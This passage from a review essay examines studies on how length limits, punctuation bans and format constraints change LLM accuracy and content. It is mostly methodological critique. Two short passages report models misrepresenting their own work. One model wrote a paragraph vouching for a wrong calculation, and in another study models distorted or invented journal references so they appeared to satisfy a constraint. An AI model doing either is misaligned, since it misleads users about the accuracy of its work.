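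*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of length. The researchers had models paraphrase 397 single-sentence scientific findings or rewrite them as news, and a model judged whether each new version sounded more or less certain than the original. The news versions sounded more certain in 49.9% of cases for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 15.1% for GPT-5.4. Many of these shifts were slight. When the researchers counted only clear changes in either direction, the rates for the five models in their main test were 4% to 16%.

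Shorter outputs were more likely to sound more certain, as one would expect if models save words by deleting hedges. But even in rewrites within one word of the original's length, several models made roughly half of the news versions sound more certain than the original, so shortening is only part of the cause. A news style also encourages stronger verbs such as "discovered", which add no words when they replace "suggest".

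Repeated rewriting can make claims sound more certain. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, starting each round from the previous version, 20% sounded more certain after one round and 40% after five. The experiment had no length target, but it suggests a risk in repeatedly revising a summary to reach one. Checking the final version against the source would be a sensible precaution.

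Qualifiers also limit who or what a result applies to. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. One abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks, at two particular doses, in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B summarized this as a general statement that the drug is effective and safe for such patients.

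When simply asked to summarize 100 medical abstracts, Llama 3.3 70B introduced a broader conclusion in 71 cases, ChatGPT-4o in 48 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 14. Even changing "lowered" to "lowers" counted as broadening the conclusion. Under the same definition, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in summaries of the same articles written by experts for a medical newsletter.

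Summaries of medical notes can both omit findings and drop qualifiers. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, asked three models for concise summaries that one clinician could hand to another. The summaries kept only 50% to 55% of the conditions and findings that software had marked in the source. Of those they kept, 38% to 42% lost the words expressing certainty or doubt and became definite statements, as when "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia". Some of the omissions were probably reasonable, because about a third of the marked items recorded the absence of a condition. The software was also right only 82% of the time in a manual check.

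Instructions can help, depending on their wording. When Du and colleagues told the models to add nothing and preserve uncertain statements, the share that became definite fell to between 24% and 29%, and the summaries kept more of the marked items. Belem and colleagues reduced changes in certainty by asking models to keep it the same, but around 40% of rewrites still changed it. By contrast, Peters and Chin-Yee found that a general instruction not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. The studies used different models and tasks, but the results suggest that naming the qualifiers to keep works better than asking only for accuracy.

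Shortening a text removes some kinds of hedges more than others. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), summaries of Japanese YouTube videos had fewer conversational hedges than the transcripts, but the number of formal hedges rose slightly. Some of the lost hedges may have been just habits of speech, so a simple count of hedging words can overstate the loss of meaning.

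### What gets left out

Summaries are most likely to lose specific details. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) sorted the key facts in 16 novels into central themes, supporting ideas and specific details. Eight models wrote summaries in answer to questions about the books, and they had the most trouble with the specific details. A summary can therefore convey the main point but leave out a number or condition that the reader needs.

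Whether an omission matters depends on what the reader will ask. *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (2026) tested this with summaries limited to 25% of the source's tokens. The models wrote some summaries for a question they knew in advance and others for questions they would not see. On the unseen questions, summaries by GPT-6.1 Sol scored 3.3 points higher than those by Qwen3.8 Flash. But GPT-6.1 Sol also used more of the available length, so its higher score could come from a better choice of facts, longer summaries, or both. Even this recent model exceeded the limit in 74.3% of its general summaries, and software cut them off.

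Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, avoided cut-offs by limiting the number of sentences instead. Their software selects sentences from several drafts that are relevant, well supported and do not repeat each other. This improved factuality scores, which do not count omissions and so can't show which important facts a lower sentence limit excludes.

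A cut-off can also remove a fact that the model had kept. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes an agent that used GPT-6 Luna to maintain a summary of its earlier sessions within a word budget. One line recorded a person's favourite skincare brand. As the summary grew, that line moved from 40% of the way through the text to 93%. Over the next five sessions, every rewrite exceeded the budget, and software cut 159 to 630 words from the end of each. The line disappeared during those rewrites, and by session 50 the only mention of skincare was about someone else.

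## Brevity experiments on questions with one right answer

A short summary always leaves something out, but a short answer to a question with one right answer can be complete, as "56" is for "What is 7 times 8?" The risk with these questions is that a model may need to write out some working to reach the answer, and a request for a short reply can shorten that working too. Some researchers argue that shorter working helps, because a model that writes less has fewer chances to make a mistake.

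### Problems on which small models beat large ones

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim gave 1,485 problems to 31 models ranging in size from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The problems came from GSM8K (school mathematics), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and three multiple-choice tests of science and common sense. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion.

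Hakim then tried three prompts on those 115 problems with three small and four large models, all from 2023 and 2024. The standard prompt set no word limit. The brief prompt asked for under 50 words on GSM8K, at most 10 words on BoolQ, and a letter with one sentence of explanation on the multiple-choice tests. The third prompt asked only for the answer.

| Prompt | Large models | Small models | Gap, in points |
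|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40.2% | 84.4% | 44.2 |
| Brief | 66.5% | 81.3% | 14.8 |
| Answer only | 61.7% | 69.5% | 7.8 |

The brief prompt cut the large models' median response from 197 tokens to 78 and raised their accuracy by 26 points. On GSM8K and one of the science tests, the large models overtook the small ones, although these results come from only 13 and 11 problems. On BoolQ, the gap between them did not shrink (23.5 points before, 24.3 after). Hakim concludes that large models elaborate until they make mistakes, and that standard prompts therefore lead people to underestimate them. That may be partly right, but the study's problem selection and prompt wording probably inflate the effect.

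### Regression to the mean

The 115 problems are ones the large models did badly on. A bad result can be partly bad luck, such as a wording that happens to cause an error, and bad luck tends not to repeat. If researchers select extreme results and measure again, the new results will usually be less extreme even if nothing has improved, an effect called regression to the mean.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with wording A and again with wording B, which is no better. It misses 20 questions each time. Ten of those are too hard for it with any wording. The other ten misses in each run happen by chance and could fall on any of the remaining 90 questions.

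| Correct answers | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 questions missed with wording A | 0 | about 9 |
| The other 80 questions | 80 | about 71 |
| All 100 questions | 80 | 80 |

A researcher who tried wording B only on the 20 missed questions would see accuracy rise from 0% to 45% and might recommend it to everyone.

Hakim's models always chose the most likely next token, so repeating the standard prompt should give much the same answers. Regression to the mean therefore shows up only when the prompt changes, where it looks like an effect of the change. Averaging over 11 large models reduces the role of luck, but related models can fail on the same wording. Scores also had plenty of room to recover, since large models scored 78.7% on the problems the paper classes as normal.

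Hakim picked the four large models partly because they seemed especially prone to overelaborate, and acknowledges that the reduction in the gap is therefore an upper bound.

The small models' scores suggest that regression is not the whole explanation. The selection favoured problems on which small models had done well, so their scores should have fallen, but they fell only 3.1 points with the brief prompt. Either the regression was modest or the brief prompt helped the small models too. Running the brief prompt on the other 1,370 problems would show whether it raises accuracy overall or only changes which problems the models get wrong.

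### What else changed in the prompt

On the multiple-choice tests, the standard prompt gave the question followed by "Answer:" without asking for a letter, while the brief prompt asked for one. The scoring software marked a response wrong if it found no letter, so a model that gave the right option in words could fail with the standard prompt and pass with the brief one. The software could also misread a response, because one of its rules took the first isolated A, B, C or D in the last sentence as the answer, and that could be the article "A".

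When the tests are weighted by number of problems, the three multiple-choice tests account for about nine tenths of the narrowing in the gap. This is a reason to suspect the scoring, though errors of this kind are usually rare. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) found that similar software failed to extract an answer from 5.5% of free-form responses by eight small models, and from 8.2% when the models reasoned step by step. The rate was 0.6% when the prompt fixed the answer format.

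Hakim checked 200 random responses and found that the software had read 98.5% of them correctly. But errors would be more common among the selected problems, because if the software misread several large models' answers to a problem, it would look like one that large models fail. If every error fell within the selected 7.7% of problems, an overall error rate of 1.5% would mean a rate of nearly 20% among those problems. Faulty extraction could therefore explain part of the 26-point gain, but probably not all of it.

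Truncation is a less likely cause. The software stopped responses at 512 tokens, but the large models averaged 202 tokens on these problems, so the limit probably cut off few responses.

For BoolQ, the standard prompt already told models to answer with only "Yes" or "No", while the brief prompt allowed ten words and asked for a reason. Hakim suggests that the gap remained because models need to elaborate to combine information from a passage. A simpler explanation is that the brief prompt asked for more text than the standard one.

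The answer-only prompt doesn't show whether elaboration caused the large models' errors or whether they mainly needed an instruction to give a letter. They kept 21.5 points of their gain with this prompt, which is consistent with both explanations. Both groups did worse with it than with the brief prompt, so some working seems to help. The gap between the groups narrowed to 7.8 points, but about two fifths of the narrowing came from the small models getting worse.

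### Forcing an early answer

Another kind of experiment interrupts the model instead of asking it to be brief. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint*, tested 30 open models on GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems. They compared two ways of enforcing a token budget. One cut off the response at the limit. The other inserted "Time's Up! Therefore, the final answer is:" 25 tokens before the limit, and the model used the remaining tokens to answer.

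Forcing an answer gave higher accuracy at tight budgets, because a response that stops partway through the working often contains no answer. The researchers report only this method's results in their other comparisons.

The order of the model's response also affected accuracy. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and another asked for a quick answer followed by a check. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

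| Model | 150 tokens, step by step | 150 tokens, answer first | 4,096 tokens, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% | 78.2% | 91.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 39.0% | 82.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 56.3% | 88.8% | 95.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.8% | 85.6% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 72.3% | 76.7% | 94.5% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 45.7% | 60.9% | 95.5% |

With step-by-step prompts and budgets of 100 to 400 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B outperformed the 14B version, whose full solutions were longer. The larger model did worse because it was further from finishing when it reached the limit, not because it reasoned worse. When it gave its answer first, it outperformed the smaller model at 150 tokens.

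Qwen2.5-32B had the highest accuracy of all 30 models at 50 and 150 tokens on GSM8K and at 100 and 200 tokens on MATH500, each time with the answer-first prompt. On MATH500 it also beat the reasoning models of its size at every budget up to 1,000 tokens. The reasoning models' longer working gave them an advantage only at larger budgets. When time was limited instead of tokens, models of around 7 billion parameters did best at the tightest limits because they generate each token faster.

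These results don't show what a model would do if a user asked for a 150-token solution. The prompt warned the model that it might be interrupted but did not say when, so the model could not plan a solution to fit. Sun and colleagues left limits out of the prompt because earlier studies had found that models often ignore them or perform worse with them. *From Long to Short* (2025) did put a limit in the prompt, on the number of steps Llama 3.1 8B could use on MATH500. The model wrote less under tighter limits, but wrong answers became more common among its shortest responses.

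The ranking of newer models also changes as the token budget grows. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) set hard token limits and did not force models to answer when they reached them. On GSM8K, Llama 3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4% to 48.6% at 256 tokens, but at 4,096 tokens GPT-OSS 20B was the best of the four models, with 94.9%. Truncation explains some of these changes. At 4,096 tokens, Qwen3-32B still had not finished its responses to 59.7% of a set of graduate-level science questions, and each unfinished response counted as wrong.

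Guedes de Souza and Panisson also found that between 3% and 19% of questions went from right to wrong when the token limit increased, even when they counted only finished responses. They attribute this to overthinking. But a model does not normally see its token limit, and the researchers used settings meant to make it write the same text every time, so a response that was complete at 1,024 tokens should be identical at 4,096. Variation between runs that should have matched is a more likely cause, and it would add to the regression to the mean in any study that retests only failed problems.

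### What surplus text contains

In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) studied how much of an answer users need. They gave 1,024 questions from each of five datasets to 12 models, including GPT-4o mini and several small open models. Most questions were factual and had short reference answers. The models nearly always wrote more than the reference. On questions about tweets, the reference answers averaged 4 tokens, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers averaged 13 and Phi-3-mini's averaged 1,672.

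Two of the researchers marked up 500 responses and sorted the text into six categories:

- **Minimal answer** (about 42%) is the shortest text that answers the question, whether or not it is correct.
- **Additional helpful information** (21%) adds context, such as a remark about art in Paris after naming it as the capital of France.
- **Irrelevant information** (18%) includes invented digressions and repeated strings of text.
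- **Reasoning and explanation** (11.5%) shows how the model reached the answer.
- **Conversational text** (5%) includes phrases such as "I hope that helps!"
- **Redundant information** (the remaining 2% or so) repeats what the response has already said.

The irrelevant text came largely from the Phi-3 and Llama 3 models, so the average does not describe a typical current assistant.

Of the prompts tested, "Only provide the minimal answer" worked best, shortening responses by about 60% on average and cutting energy use by 28%. The low end of the reported 25% to 60% energy saving is therefore the average for the better prompts, and the high end is the best single case, a 58% reduction.

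The claim that quality was preserved is based on ROUGE-L, the word-overlap score. Precision is the share of the response that matches the reference, recall is the share of the reference that appears in the response, and F1 combines the two. The table gives averages over the ten open models, calculated from the paper's figures.

| Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No length instruction | 13.6 | 52.1 | 15.5 |
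| "Answer briefly" | 19.8 | 49.0 | 20.3 |
| "Only provide the minimal answer" | 30.0 | 42.6 | 24.9 |

F1 rose because the responses contained less text that wasn't in the short references. Recall fell for all ten models with the minimal-answer prompt. The paper describes the drop as marginal, but Gemma 2 9B's fall from 57.0 to 36.6 seems too large to call marginal. Some of the lost words may not matter. When asked to convert 29 cm to metres, Gemma replied "0.29" and left out the unit, which the question had already given.

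ROUGE doesn't measure whether an answer is true either. One of the paper's examples of a successfully shortened response is Gemma's advice to an iPhone owner to turn on Miracast on a television, but iPhones do not support Miracast. The model might have made the same mistake at full length. Poddar and colleagues say their approach suits factual questions and is of limited use for creative writing or decisions that need an explanation.

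A hard token limit would not have had the same effect as these prompts, because about 19% of the marked-up responses did not begin with the minimal answer.

### The answer and the working

Poddar and colleagues class reasoning as text that a short answer can leave out. That is reasonable for converting centimetres, but on a harder problem the model may need the reasoning to find the answer. If a model has no separate space for reasoning, it can only work through the problem in its visible reply, so an instruction to give only the answer removes the calculation as well as the explanation.

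In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how brevity affects accuracy in six recent models. Even with its thinking mode off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote out some reasoning in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended questions. For the five models whose thinking could be turned off completely, strict prompts to give only the answer raised the share of answer-only replies from almost zero to about 40%. Accuracy fell by about 15 points on open-ended questions but stayed fairly stable on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

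That difference limits what the answer-only results in *Brevity Constraints* can show, since 102 of its 115 problems were yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. A user who wants a bare number from a model that does no separate working before it replies would do better to let it calculate first and put the answer on the last line. Putting the answer first, which helped in Sun and colleagues' tests, makes sense when the output may be cut off.

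A reasoning model can give a short answer after long working, so the two lengths need not change together. *Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026) measured how much of the working in Qwen3.5-9B contributed to the answer. Lorup made the model answer from its working so far every 2,048 tokens, then found the point after which all these early answers matched the final one. On two sets of problems, 54% and 64% of the working came after that point.

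A user couldn't simply halve the working, because the point at which the answer stops changing is visible only in hindsight. An answer that has stayed the same for a while may still change. When Lorup stopped the model as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed, accuracy fell by 2.4 to 9.2 points.

Training worked better than stopping early. Lorup had the model solve each training problem four times, kept the two shortest correct solutions, and trained the model on them, along with a small share of answers that combined several attempts. After two rounds, the resulting model, Concise-9B, used about a third fewer tokens on 8,983 new problems and scored 82.0%, compared with 82.2% before training. The saving depends on how much unnecessary working a model produces before training. The same training reduced the tokens used by another model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, by only 1% to 4%.

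Shorter working lowered accuracy on problems that needed a lot of working. When both models could use up to 80,000 tokens, Concise-9B solved 25 fewer of 1,276 hard problems than the other model, and 15 of those losses were in competition mathematics. The experiment shortened the working through training and did not test what happens when a user asks a reasoning model for a shorter visible answer. If the model works as long as before, the request should do little harm to a calculation, but the answer can still omit a correction that the reader needs, as in Giskard's conciseness test.

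## Experiments on the content lost when a constraint is added

Several studies from 2026 measure how much content an answer loses when the task stays the same but the prompt adds a constraint that should not matter. A ban on commas is an example of such a constraint, because a writer can state almost any fact without commas. If the answer loses facts under the ban, the user gets less content without asking for less. Someone who asks for a shorter answer, by contrast, accepts that it will contain less.

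### Explanations without commas

In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave seven instruction-tuned models 40 requests for explanations, advice, comparisons and technical descriptions, such as a simple account of how vaccines work. The models answered each request without restrictions and under eight bans. GPT-4o then rated each restricted answer and its unrestricted counterpart, shown side by side in random order, from 1 to 10 for comprehensiveness, which covered depth, detail and examples.

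The result is the change in the average score:

change = (score with the ban − score without it) / score without it

Llama 3.1 8B scored 8.95 without a ban and 6.17 when it had to avoid commas, a loss of 31%. The table shows the losses for four of the models.

| Ban | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commas | 24% | 31% | 42% | 71% |
| Colons | 17% | 28% | 30% | 44% |
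| Semicolons | 13% | 26% | 33% | 42% |
| Lists | 3% | 17% | 15% | 18% |
| The word "the" | 20% | 24% | 32% | 51% |
| Five linking words, such as "however" | 16% | 23% | 27% | 37% |
| Commas and colons | 35% | 32% | 41% | 71% |
| Commas and lists | 11% | 27% | 27% | 51% |
| Average | 17% | 26% | 31% | 48% |

The other three models lost 35% to 38% on average. The paper's headline range of 14% to 48% combines results from two judges, since the 14% is Mistral's loss as judged by GPT-4o mini. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 also judged three of the models, the losses were 18% to 49%.

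The comma ban cut Llama's average answer from 685 tokens to 297. Llama's and Qwen's answers complied with the bans about 95% of the time, so they would have scored high on a compliance benchmark.

Banning semicolons caused a 42% loss for Qwen, even though few explanations need them. In all four models, banning both commas and lists did less harm than banning commas alone. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues argue that instruction tuning teaches models a few templates for good answers and that a ban blocks these templates. If so, a second ban should increase the loss. It probably didn't because the instruction against lists also included a direction to write "flowing prose paragraphs". Some of the loss may therefore occur because a ban alone doesn't specify what sort of answer to write instead.

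The researchers also tried four instructions that companies really use, on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B:

- A strictly professional tone cost 13% and 20%.
- A ban on openers such as "Certainly!" cost 18% and 40%. Qwen's average answer fell from 448 words to 113.
- An instruction to hedge with words such as "may" cost 26% and 27%.
- Plain language cost 33% and 50%, but this instruction also banned jargon, so it asked for some of the loss.

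The result for hedging means that people who ask for qualifiers to keep a text accurate may get a less complete text.

All seven models date from 2024 and 2025, and four of them have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Within the Llama family, the 70-billion-parameter model lost more than the small one. The researchers stopped every answer at 1,024 tokens, which probably cut off some of Llama's longest answers written without the ban and would make its losses look smaller than they were. The experiment can't show what a ban does to the much longer answers that many newer models write.

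### Lost facts or lost padding

A judge biased toward long answers could have produced these scores even if the bans removed only padding. To check, the researchers had GPT-4o list the factual claims in the free answers to eight of the questions and look for each one in the restricted answers, accepting any paraphrase. The restricted answers were 49.0% as long as the free ones and contained 49.8% of their claims. If the bans had removed only padding, the restricted answers would have contained most of the claims.

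| Model | Claims kept, all bans | Length kept, all bans | Claims kept, list ban | Length kept, list ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 54% | 59% | 59% | 106% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 61% | 59% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 27% | 56% | 69% |

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues regard the list ban as the clearest case. Answers without lists kept 89% of their length on average but only 58% of their claims, so shortening can't explain the missing claims.

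But the same figures weaken the main result. Mistral's answers without lists were longer than the originals and scored only 3% lower for comprehensiveness, yet 41% of the original claims were missing, so Mistral must have replaced many of them with other claims. A model that answers the same question twice without the ban will also include partly different facts, and the paper doesn't report how many claims two such answers share. If they share about 60%, most of the apparent loss for Llama and Mistral is ordinary variation. Qwen's 38% would still be a clear loss.

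The strongest evidence comes from ten human raters with graduate training in science or engineering, who compared 960 pairs of answers without being told about the bans. Their scores for comprehensiveness fell by 17% for Mistral, 27% for Llama and 47% for Qwen, close to the drops in GPT-4o's scores.

The raters also scored conciseness and readability, so that the researchers could separate content from presentation. According to the paper, content scores fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as presentation scores. The content average leaves out correctness, which the paper lists as a content criterion. With correctness included, the range is 1.3 to 2.0. Content scores still fell more than presentation scores, as one would expect if readers were missing real information. The raters' instructions probably made the difference smaller, because under them a short answer with little in it did not count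 as concise.

### Evidence for a planning failure

A model might write less without commas because it can't write well without them, or because the ban leads it to attempt a smaller answer. In an experiment to distinguish these explanations, three models answered ten questions freely and then rewrote their answers without commas or without the word "the". When the ban was in the original prompt, Llama's answers were 49% as long as its unrestricted answers, Mistral's 52% and Qwen's 13%. The rewritten answers were 96%, 91% and 59% as long, respectively.

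Qwen explained vaccines in 402 words with no ban and in 55 words when banned from using "the". When it rewrote the long version without "the", it used 323 words and kept all seven numbered steps. Qwen did much worse without commas. Even its rewritten answers were only 40% as long as the originals, so it may really have trouble writing without commas.

These results show that the models can write long answers under a ban. They are weaker evidence that writing in two passes preserves content, because length was the only measure here. The rewriting prompt also included an instruction to stay comprehensive, which the one-pass prompt lacked. Adding that instruction to the one-pass prompt might have recovered some of the loss.

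Two studies of output formats support the two-pass method with better measures. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked five models to write in LaTeX, a markup language for documents. Writing directly in LaTeX lowered a judge's quality scores by 5 to 16 points out of 100, while writing a draft without the format and then converting it lowered them by 0.5 to 7. Removing the markup before judging made little difference, so the writing itself had got worse. On reasoning problems, converting a free-form answer recovered most of the accuracy lost to the format.

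In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) tested a long template in JSON, a data format with named fields. On hard mathematics problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 89% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 54% when it reasoned inside the template, and 82% when it reasoned first and filled in the template afterwards. Much of the loss came from answers that ran out of tokens, but GPT-4o mini lost 28 points even with four times the usual token limit. A prose prompt that asked for the same details lowered Haiku's score by only 8 points, so most of the loss came from the format rather than the longer prompt.

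Stronger models lost much less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same with and without the template, and three newer closed models in Lee and colleagues' tests lost almost nothing when a prompt asked for a format. But Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 fewer of 133 problems from a harder competition. This suggests that strong models have more capacity than most tasks need, although nobody has repeated the comma experiment on them.

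### What the probes and base models add

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also trained probes on the models' activations to predict the length of an answer before the model began writing. They used 40 questions in three versions: free, without commas and without "the". They measured the probes' accuracy with R²:

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the probe / squared errors of always guessing the average length)

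A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe no better than a constant guess scores 0. The best scores for five instruction-tuned models ranged from 0.51 for Mistral to 0.94 for Qwen3-30B, with higher scores for the models that lost more content. The researchers take this as evidence that the model is set to give a short answer before it starts generating text.

As with Dong and colleagues' length probes, there is a simpler explanation. A probe could predict length fairly well by detecting only whether the prompt contained a ban. Suppose free answers average 400 words, and the answers to each version of the prompt have a standard deviation of 100 words. If both bans cut the average to 55 words, such a probe would reach an R² of 0.73. If they cut it only to 210 words, it would reach 0.45. The score would be higher when the bans shortened answers more, even if the activations contained no plan. In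 Qwen2.5-7B, activations from the first layer already gave an R² of 0.77, which also suggests that the probe relied on something simple in the prompt. A fairer test would be whether a probe can predict differences in length among answers to prompts with the same ban.

The comparison with base models, which have had no instruction tuning, has a similar weakness. Under the same eight bans, the Llama base model lost 8% and the Mistral base model lost 11%, while the Qwen base model gained 7%. The paper attributes the difference to instruction tuning. But it reports compliance only for instruction-tuned models, and if a base model ignored a ban on commas, the ban would not be expected to make it write less. The base models also wrote poorer answers without the bans, at around 6 out of 10, so they had less to lose. The tuned Mistral model lost only 6 percentage points more than its base model.

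The evidence favours a planning failure, mainly because of the rewriting experiment. The results from the probes and base models are consistent with this explanation but add little support.

### Single scores and paired comparisons

The measured loss depended heavily on whether the judge scored the answers separately or together. When GPT-4o mini scored Llama's answers one at a time, the bans lowered the average score by 3.5%. When it saw the free and restricted answers together, the loss was 23.4%. For the list ban, there was no loss with separate scoring and a 13% loss with paired scoring.

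Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that separate scoring misses most of the damage, because a short answer can look good until the judge compares it with a fuller one. That is plausible, but the two tests also used different criteria. The separate score averaged informativeness, depth, clarity and helpfulness, and the judge was told to ignore formatting. The paired score covered only comprehensiveness, and the judge was told to give credit for "structured explanation". A short, clear answer would do better on the separate score's criteria whether the judge saw it alone or beside a fuller one.

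Paired judging also tends to exaggerate differences between answers. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took the losing answer from each pair and made it wordier, more assertive or more flattering without improving it. This changed the verdict in about 35% of paired comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when the judge scored each answer separately. When two answers had followed their instructions equally well, paired judges declared a tie at most 7% of the time. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judge models picked winners between answers whose separate scores did not differ significantly, and often changed their choice when asked again.

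Neither method is better for every purpose. According to earlier work reviewed in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), paired verdicts agree more with human verdicts but are more biased towards wordiness and tone. The human ratings in the comma experiment can't show which method is better, because the raters also saw the answers in pairs. Llama's answers became so much shorter that its true loss is probably well above 3.5%, but 23% may be too high.

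Some of the evidence that MarkerGen and Plan-and-Write control length without hurting quality is that scores barely changed, but a judge that scores texts separately might not notice missing content. Retkowski and Waibel compared texts in pairs, but only texts of similar length. Counting how many facts from a fixed list each text includes avoids both problems, provided the list contains what a good answer needs and not just what one earlier answer happened to include.

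### Constraints taken from a model's own answers

A ban on commas forces a model to write in an unfamiliar way. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, looked for a loss even when the constraint describes what the model would have done anyway. Their measure, SustainScore, has three steps:

1. A model solves a set of tasks, and the researchers keep only those it gets right.
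2. They derive five constraints from each correct answer, covering length, keywords, style, method and structure.
3. The model solves the same tasks again with the constraints in the prompt. SustainScore is the percentage it still gets right.

The experiments tested 21 models on mathematics, programming and questions that require combining several facts. When a constraint was added, the average share of correct answers that a model kept ranged from 64% for a very small Qwen model to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 mini kept 94% of its correct answers in mathematics but only 51% in programming, although it followed 91% of the instructions on IFEval.

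The researchers then added one constraint at a time for the 15 smaller models.

| Task | Length | Keywords | Style | Method | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 87.5% | 89.0% | 89.6% | 90.4% | 90.3% |
| Combining facts | 70.1% | 73.2% | 74.2% | 74.9% | 77.4% |
| Programming | 73.9% | 70.0% | 83.0% | 86.9% | 87.4% |

Length constraints did the most harm on average, and keyword constraints did nearly as much. Lack of room can't be the cause, because the model had already given a correct answer that met the constraint. Lack of room also didn't explain Chen and colleagues' results on false claims.

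But part of the loss is probably regression to the mean, as in Hakim's brevity experiment, because some of the answers that the researchers kept were correct only by chance.

As a control, Qi and colleagues paraphrased the mathematics problems to make them as long as the versions with constraints, without adding any requirements. Six models kept 93% to 98% of their correct answers after paraphrasing, compared with 86% to 91% with all five constraints. For five of the six models, the drop from paraphrasing was about half of the total loss or more, though the paper calls it negligible. The constraints themselves still seem to harm mathematics, lowering the share of correct answers kept by roughly 3 to 8 percentage points beyond the effect of paraphrasing.

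The researchers did not report this control for the other tasks, where it matters more. The models answered only 13% to 45% of the fact-combining questions correctly in the first place, so lucky answers probably made up a larger share of the correct ones. The 70% for length constraints on those questions therefore doesn't show that length instructions caused a 30% loss.

The paper's examples show two kinds of failure. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add up three people's crabs in at least 18 full sentences, while also following rules on style, method and a banned word. It correctly found that they had 40, 36 and 46 crabs, but gave the total as 86 instead of 122. It then wrote a paragraph saying that its calculations were accurate. In the other, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to use the word "close" in a function or variable name, and added it to the function name the user had specified. The logic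 was right, but any program that called the function by its original name would fail.

Telling the model to put correctness first, or to think before applying the constraints, made little difference overall. Both instructions kept the task and the constraints in one prompt, whereas the two-pass methods let the model finish an answer before it has to apply the constraint.

### When the facts do not fit the constraint

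For some constraints, few true answers exist. In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for famous journal articles on 25 topics in computer science, where much of the best-known work appears at conferences. The models had no search tool and could not reply that they didn't know. They had to give ten articles per topic and fill in every field, including volume and page numbers. Twenty students looked up the 250 references from each condition.

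| Result | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference paper or preprint, presented as such | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Conference paper or preprint, presented as a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Invented paper | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| None of these problems | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |

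The figures for invented papers come from the study's counts, and the last row is what remains after subtracting the others.

Reasoning made both models much more likely to follow the constraint, but also more likely to alter facts to fit it. For instance, one model attributed the NeurIPS paper Autoformer to an IEEE journal and made up a volume and page numbers. Such errors are hard to catch because a reader who searches for the title will find a real paper. The increase in invented papers was statistically significant only for Gemini.

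Niimi describes this as an exchange of honest violations for distortions. The last row of the table suggests a more favourable reading, at least for GPT-5.2. Real journal articles replaced most of the conference papers that disappeared, though some had mistakes in the details. Reasoning gave users more of what they asked for, but also more errors that look like compliance. The number of fully accurate references of any kind rose from 140 to 166 for GPT-5.2 but fell from 158 to 123 for Gemini.

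The prompt made these errors more likely because it gave the model no option to leave out information it didn't have. A user could instead ask for up to ten articles and allow empty fields, but the study did not test this.

### From punctuation bans to word limits

A model can nearly always meet a length cap truthfully by leaving something out, so the journal experiment is only an analogy for caps. It is a closer analogy for minimum lengths and templates, where a model may have more space or more headings than facts. But nobody has shown that reasoning models invent more facts to reach a word count.

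The percentages from the comma experiment don't apply to word limits either, because a word limit explicitly requires a shorter answer, while a ban on commas shortens it only as a side effect. As with the comma ban, the whole prompt probably affects what content a model includes under a word limit, and the model may write an answer with less content instead of condensing a full one.

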